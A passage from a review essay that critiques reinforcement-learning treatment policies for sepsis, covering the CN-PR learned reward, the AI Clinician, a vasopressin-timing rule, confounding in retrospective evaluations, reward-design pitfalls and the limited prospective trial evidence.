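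Support-free days are a reasonable outcome in a randomized trial. The groups start out equally sick, and doctors in both can give vasopressors when patients need them, so fewer days on the drug suggest faster recovery. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work on septic shock in which organ support differed between groups although mortality did not. But in their regression, the doses patients received determine how far they are from the policy. Patients given low doses are close to a low-dose policy and also tend to have more support-free days, so that policy does well even if following it doesn't help patients.

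Tan and colleagues' definition of shock also fits poorly with the new Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. They count a 70-year-old with a mean pressure of 62 mmHg and no vasopressor as still in shock because their threshold is 65 mmHg, but that pressure is within the range the guidelines now suggest for such a patient. The median age in their MIMIC-IV group was 68, so this could affect many patients.

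The discharge score is more informative because it contains no doses. CN-PR's coefficient of −0.47 is stronger than the survival reward's −0.33, and their intervals don't overlap, but CN-PR's interval does overlap with the SOFA and lactate reward's. This is probably the best evidence that the learned reward produced a better policy, but it's still weak because patients who get more treatment are usually sicker and less likely to go straight home.

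Tan and colleagues adjusted for severity at baseline, but from their tables, distance from the CN-PR policy appears to be partly a measure of severity. In the regression for fluid, each point of baseline SOFA adds 10.3 mL per step when the model also includes distance from random doses, 8.2 mL when it includes distance from the survival policy, and only 4.8 mL when it includes distance from the CN-PR policy. Distance from CN-PR therefore overlaps heavily with how sick patients were at the start. The regression can correct for this baseline severity, but not for later changes in severity.

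Differences in fluid and vasopressor doses are also unlikely to fully explain an association with death this large. Each standard deviation of distance from the CN-PR policy is associated with as much extra risk of death as four additional points of baseline SOFA.

### The random policy and the missing baseline

Tan and colleagues describe the random policy's associations as weak or inconsistent, and take this as evidence that their other results are not artifacts of the method. That description fits the results for death in MIMIC-IV, but not those for the end of shock. Each standard deviation of distance from the random policy's doses was associated with shock ending 4.17 hours sooner. This coefficient is about four fifths the size of the survival policy's, in the opposite direction.

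The dose levels probably cause this, as they did in the invented example of a random policy. Random choices from the 25 options are on average 3.2 levels from an untreated patient's doses but only 1.9 levels from the middle dose of both treatments, so the patients furthest from the policy include many who recovered quickly. If dose levels alone can produce an effect of four hours, a difference of under three hours between two trained policies is hard to interpret.

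A policy that never treats would be a more useful baseline, but it was not included. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* (2024) reports that doctors in its records gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time and neither treatment about 25%. A policy that never gives vasopressors would agree with those doctors in most steps and disagree mainly over the sickest patients. If it matched CN-PR on support-free days and time to the end of shock, CN-PR's lead on those outcomes would mean little. Tan and colleagues have published their code, so this test should be easy to add.

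### The Amsterdam results

For the Amsterdam patients, Tan and colleagues kept the Boston reward but trained new policies. The discharge score was not available there.

| Outcome | CN-PR | SOFA and lactate | Survival only | NEWS2 | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital (log odds) | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Organ support-free days | −0.59 | −0.47 | −0.52 | −0.34 | +0.04 |
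| Hours until shock ends | 5.64 | 4.22 | 4.44 | 2.45 | −3.27 |
| Fluid per step (mL) | 50.2 | 21.6 | 18.5 | 44.3 | 2.4 |
| Vasopressor per step (µg) | 7.14 | 4.18 | 5.40 | 4.61 | 0.80 |

CN-PR again has the largest coefficient for every outcome except death, so the Boston result is less likely to be due to chance. But its leads over the survival reward on support-free days and time to the end of shock are smaller, and the intervals now overlap. Two policies can differ even when their intervals overlap, especially when both estimates come from the same patients, so a direct test of the difference would be more informative.

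The most worrying result is the random policy's coefficient for death, which at 0.24 (interval 0.12 to 0.37) is not far below NEWS2's 0.31. By this measure, patients in Amsterdam were more likely to survive when their doctors' choices were closer to random ones. Random doses can't be good medicine, so some of the trained policies' association with death may be equally meaningless.

### Dosing by severity

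The strongest argument that CN-PR does more than reward low doses is that its policy recommends more treatment for sicker patients. Tan and colleagues divided patients at a baseline SOFA score of 8. Below that, the policy mostly recommended minimal treatment. At 8 and above, it shifted toward moderate amounts of fluid and selective use of vasopressors. Doctors mostly chose low-intensity treatment in both groups.

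This pattern is reassuring about the policy because it meets the first standard for sensible treatment, and a policy that never treats could not produce it. However, it doesn't show that the learned reward caused the pattern, because the comparison includes only the doctors and the CN-PR policy. The policies trained on survival or on SOFA and lactate might also increase treatment with severity, particularly since conservative Q-learning keeps all the policies near recorded practice.

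Tan and colleagues also trained models to predict the policy's choices, to see which measurements mattered most. Urine output, SOFA and the time since sepsis began were important for both the policy and the doctors. A more direct safety check would count how often the policy gives no treatment to patients with a mean pressure below 65 mmHg. Jeter and colleagues raised that concern about the AI Clinician, and the published results for CN-PR don't show whether it applies to that policy too. Three clinicians checked the grades behind the reward, but they did not rate the doses the policy recommended.

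Other learned rewards don't all change treatment in the same direction. Yu and Huang's inferred rewards and medR led to lower doses, but the reward that Perera and colleagues learned from rankings led to more vasopressor than doctors gave.

### How often policies follow the guidelines

Wu and colleagues tested several policies against rules drawn from the 2021 sepsis guidelines. They also counted doses that were dangerously low or high according to separate rules based on expert practice.

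| Policy | Follows the guidelines | Extreme doses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 94.8% | 0.54% |
| Survival reward, after the AI Clinician | 87.2% | 2.87% |
| SOFA and lactate reward, after Raghu and colleagues | 82.8% | 1.68% |
| Language model before training | 78.0% | 2.75% |
| Same model after learning from examples | 96.9% | 0.51% |
| Same model after reinforcement learning | 98.0% | 0.22% |

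The two older policies, both trained on hand-written rewards, broke the guidelines more often than doctors did. In the last three rows, nearly all of the language model's improvement came from imitating worked examples, before it had received any reward. Reinforcement learning with a reward that penalized breaking the guidelines then added only about one percentage point, but it more than halved the number of extreme doses.

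A reward may therefore be the wrong place to put firm rules. Zhao similarly argues that if an absolute clinical limit exists only as a large negative reward, a program can violate it when other rewards outweigh the penalty. A designer can instead remove forbidden treatments from the program's options. None of the policies in this comparison used a learned reward, so the comparison can't show whether a policy trained with a reward like CN-PR would follow the guidelines better or worse.

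### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent recent study in this field used a hand-set reward. When norepinephrine isn't enough to maintain blood pressure, doctors can add vasopressin, but nobody knows the best time to start. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a program to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then tested the resulting rule on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

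| | Doctors | Learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who get vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |

The odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for hour-by-hour changes in the patients' condition, which is much better than adjusting only at baseline. They also tested an outcome the rule should not affect (whether patients died in an odd- or even-numbered time block) and found no significant association.

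The reward combined death in hospital with lactate, mean blood pressure, SOFA and the norepinephrine dose. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) report in *ABC'S of AI* that its values included −20 for death and +1 for a decrease in norepinephrine. They warn that small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death.

An example supports the warning. Suppose a patient dies at hour 48. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the penalty for the death is worth −12.5 at the start. If the norepinephrine dose falls in each of the first 14 hours, those decreases are worth +13.1. Unless other parts of the reward cancel the difference of 0.6, the program's total reward is positive even though the patient dies.

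Vasopressin also makes those points easy to earn. It raises blood pressure by itself, so doctors can then reduce norepinephrine. The traditional SOFA score adds points for norepinephrine but none for vasopressin, so switching to vasopressin can also lower the score. Three of the reward's five parts can therefore favor starting vasopressin before anyone knows whether the patient benefits, the opposite of the loop in which a SOFA reward discourages vasopressors. This may help explain why the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients.

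Some evidence goes against this explanation. The rule also had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions when Kalimouttou and colleagues scored it on death alone, and the odds ratio of 0.81 doesn't depend on the reward. But the result was sensitive to the design. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when all parts of the reward had equal weights, or when the steps were 2 hours long. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

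As Murray and colleagues point out, equal weights make death count for even less. A more useful test would weight death so heavily that the other rewards could never outweigh it. If the rule still recommended vasopressin for most patients, the smaller rewards would be much less of a concern.

Murray and colleagues also object to the simple rules used for comparison in the study. One rule has a norepinephrine threshold of 0.7 µg per kg per minute, which is very late. Murray and colleagues suggest 0.25 instead, close to the learned rule's median of 0.20. A fixed threshold at that level might do as well as the learned rule, and doctors could follow it without a computer.

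The estimated benefit is larger than trials of the drug would suggest. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 in randomized trials, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Those trials tested whether vasopressin-type drugs help in general, so better timing could still matter. But the study's E-value was only 1.46, and the study lacked data on the source of infection and when doctors controlled it. A moderately strong influence from factors like these could account for the whole result. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

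A randomized trial may soon settle part of the question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes two strategies. One is to start vasopressin when the other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg of norepinephrine per kg per minute, and the other is to wait until they reach 0.4. The rule's median falls between these thresholds, while the doctors' median of 0.37 is close to the higher one.

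FDAAA TrialsTracker's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists the trial's completion date as July 31, 2026, with results due within a year of that date. The entry listed no results when the site last checked in December 2025. If earlier vasopressin saves lives in this trial, Kalimouttou and colleagues' main recommendation will look much more credible. That result would not show that hospitals need the program, since both strategies in the trial use a fixed threshold.

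### How far the evidence has climbed

In September 2026, Zhao proposed an "evidence ladder" for reinforcement learning in healthcare, with six rungs from defining the problem to monitoring a system in use. Higher rungs depend on the lower ones but don't replace them. The table shows where the CN-PR and vasopressin studies fall on the ladder.

| Rung | What it asks | CN-PR | Vasopressin rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
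| Formulation | Does the problem make clinical sense? | Clinicians checked the grades | Researchers set the reward weights in advance |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Adjustment at baseline only | Hourly adjustment |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Three other rewards and a random policy | Importance sampling and three simple rules |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Mostly, in Amsterdam | Yes at other hospitals, but not with other weights |
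| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lifecycle | Does it keep working? | Not tested | Not tested |

Zhao advises testing policies on data from later years as well as from other sites, because random splits hide changes in clinical practice. Tan and colleagues split their Boston patients at random, and the records end in 2019. A policy could do well in that test and still be out of date.

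The fifth rung matters because doctors may accept, change or ignore a policy's recommendations, so the treatment patients receive depends on both the doctor's judgment and the policy. Zhao recommends starting with a silent trial, in which the policy runs on current patients but nobody treating them sees its recommendations.

The AI Clinician has come closest to this. A study registration on MedPath, a database of clinical trials, describes a plan to run it in "shadow mode" at two British hospital trusts and then show its recommendations to doctors. A listing on Syfrah that appears to describe the same project names hospitals run by Imperial College and University College London. The listed study excludes patients whom doctors don't expect to survive 24 hours or who are not candidates for vasopressors, which should avoid some of the confusion that end-of-life decisions caused in the training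 data. The researchers plan to compare the system's decisions with the doctors' and find out whether doctors accept it, but this will not show whether patients do better.

Other studies examine how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used 24 patient scenarios with dose suggestions from the AI Clinician, including some chosen because the system agreed with doctors about only one of the two treatments. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) examined how information from AI affects reasoning about fluids, vasopressors and diuretics, which remove excess fluid. The usual 25 options don't include diuretics, so a policy trained on the standard task can recommend stopping fluids but not removing excess fluid.

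In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), five clinicians considering a sepsis case were skeptical of AI advice on the first dose of fluid but more open to it for later fluids and the choice of vasopressor. Five people are too few for firm conclusions, but their preference makes sense because doctors have a standard starting volume and less guidance on what to do next.

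Another approach is to let doctors correct a policy before it reaches a hospital. Zhang and colleagues made their recommendations for low blood pressure readable enough for experts to inspect, and improved them in response to clinicians' comments. Such a review could also reveal a fault in the reward, but an edited policy no longer shows what the reward alone would have produced.

Trial evidence is scarce across the field. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed randomized trials of such systems because most research had focused on developing models. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) describes most of the evidence on AI for fluid treatment in sepsis as retrospective and hypothesis-generating.

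None of these bedside studies compares one kind of reward with another. The AI Clinician studies all use a policy trained on survival, and VASSPR compares two thresholds for starting a drug. Only retrospective studies have varied the reward while keeping the learning method the same.

A silent trial would be an easy way to start, because a hospital can run several policies on the same patients without affecting their care. When the policies disagree, researchers could ask the doctor on duty which dose seems better. That doctor knows things the records leave out and, unlike someone writing a discharge summary, doesn't yet know how the patient will do. Finding out which policy is better for patients would still take a randomized trial. Since the CN-PR and survival policies have nearly the same association with death, that trial would probably also need to measure recovery, using an outcome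 that doesn't improve just because patients get less of a drug.
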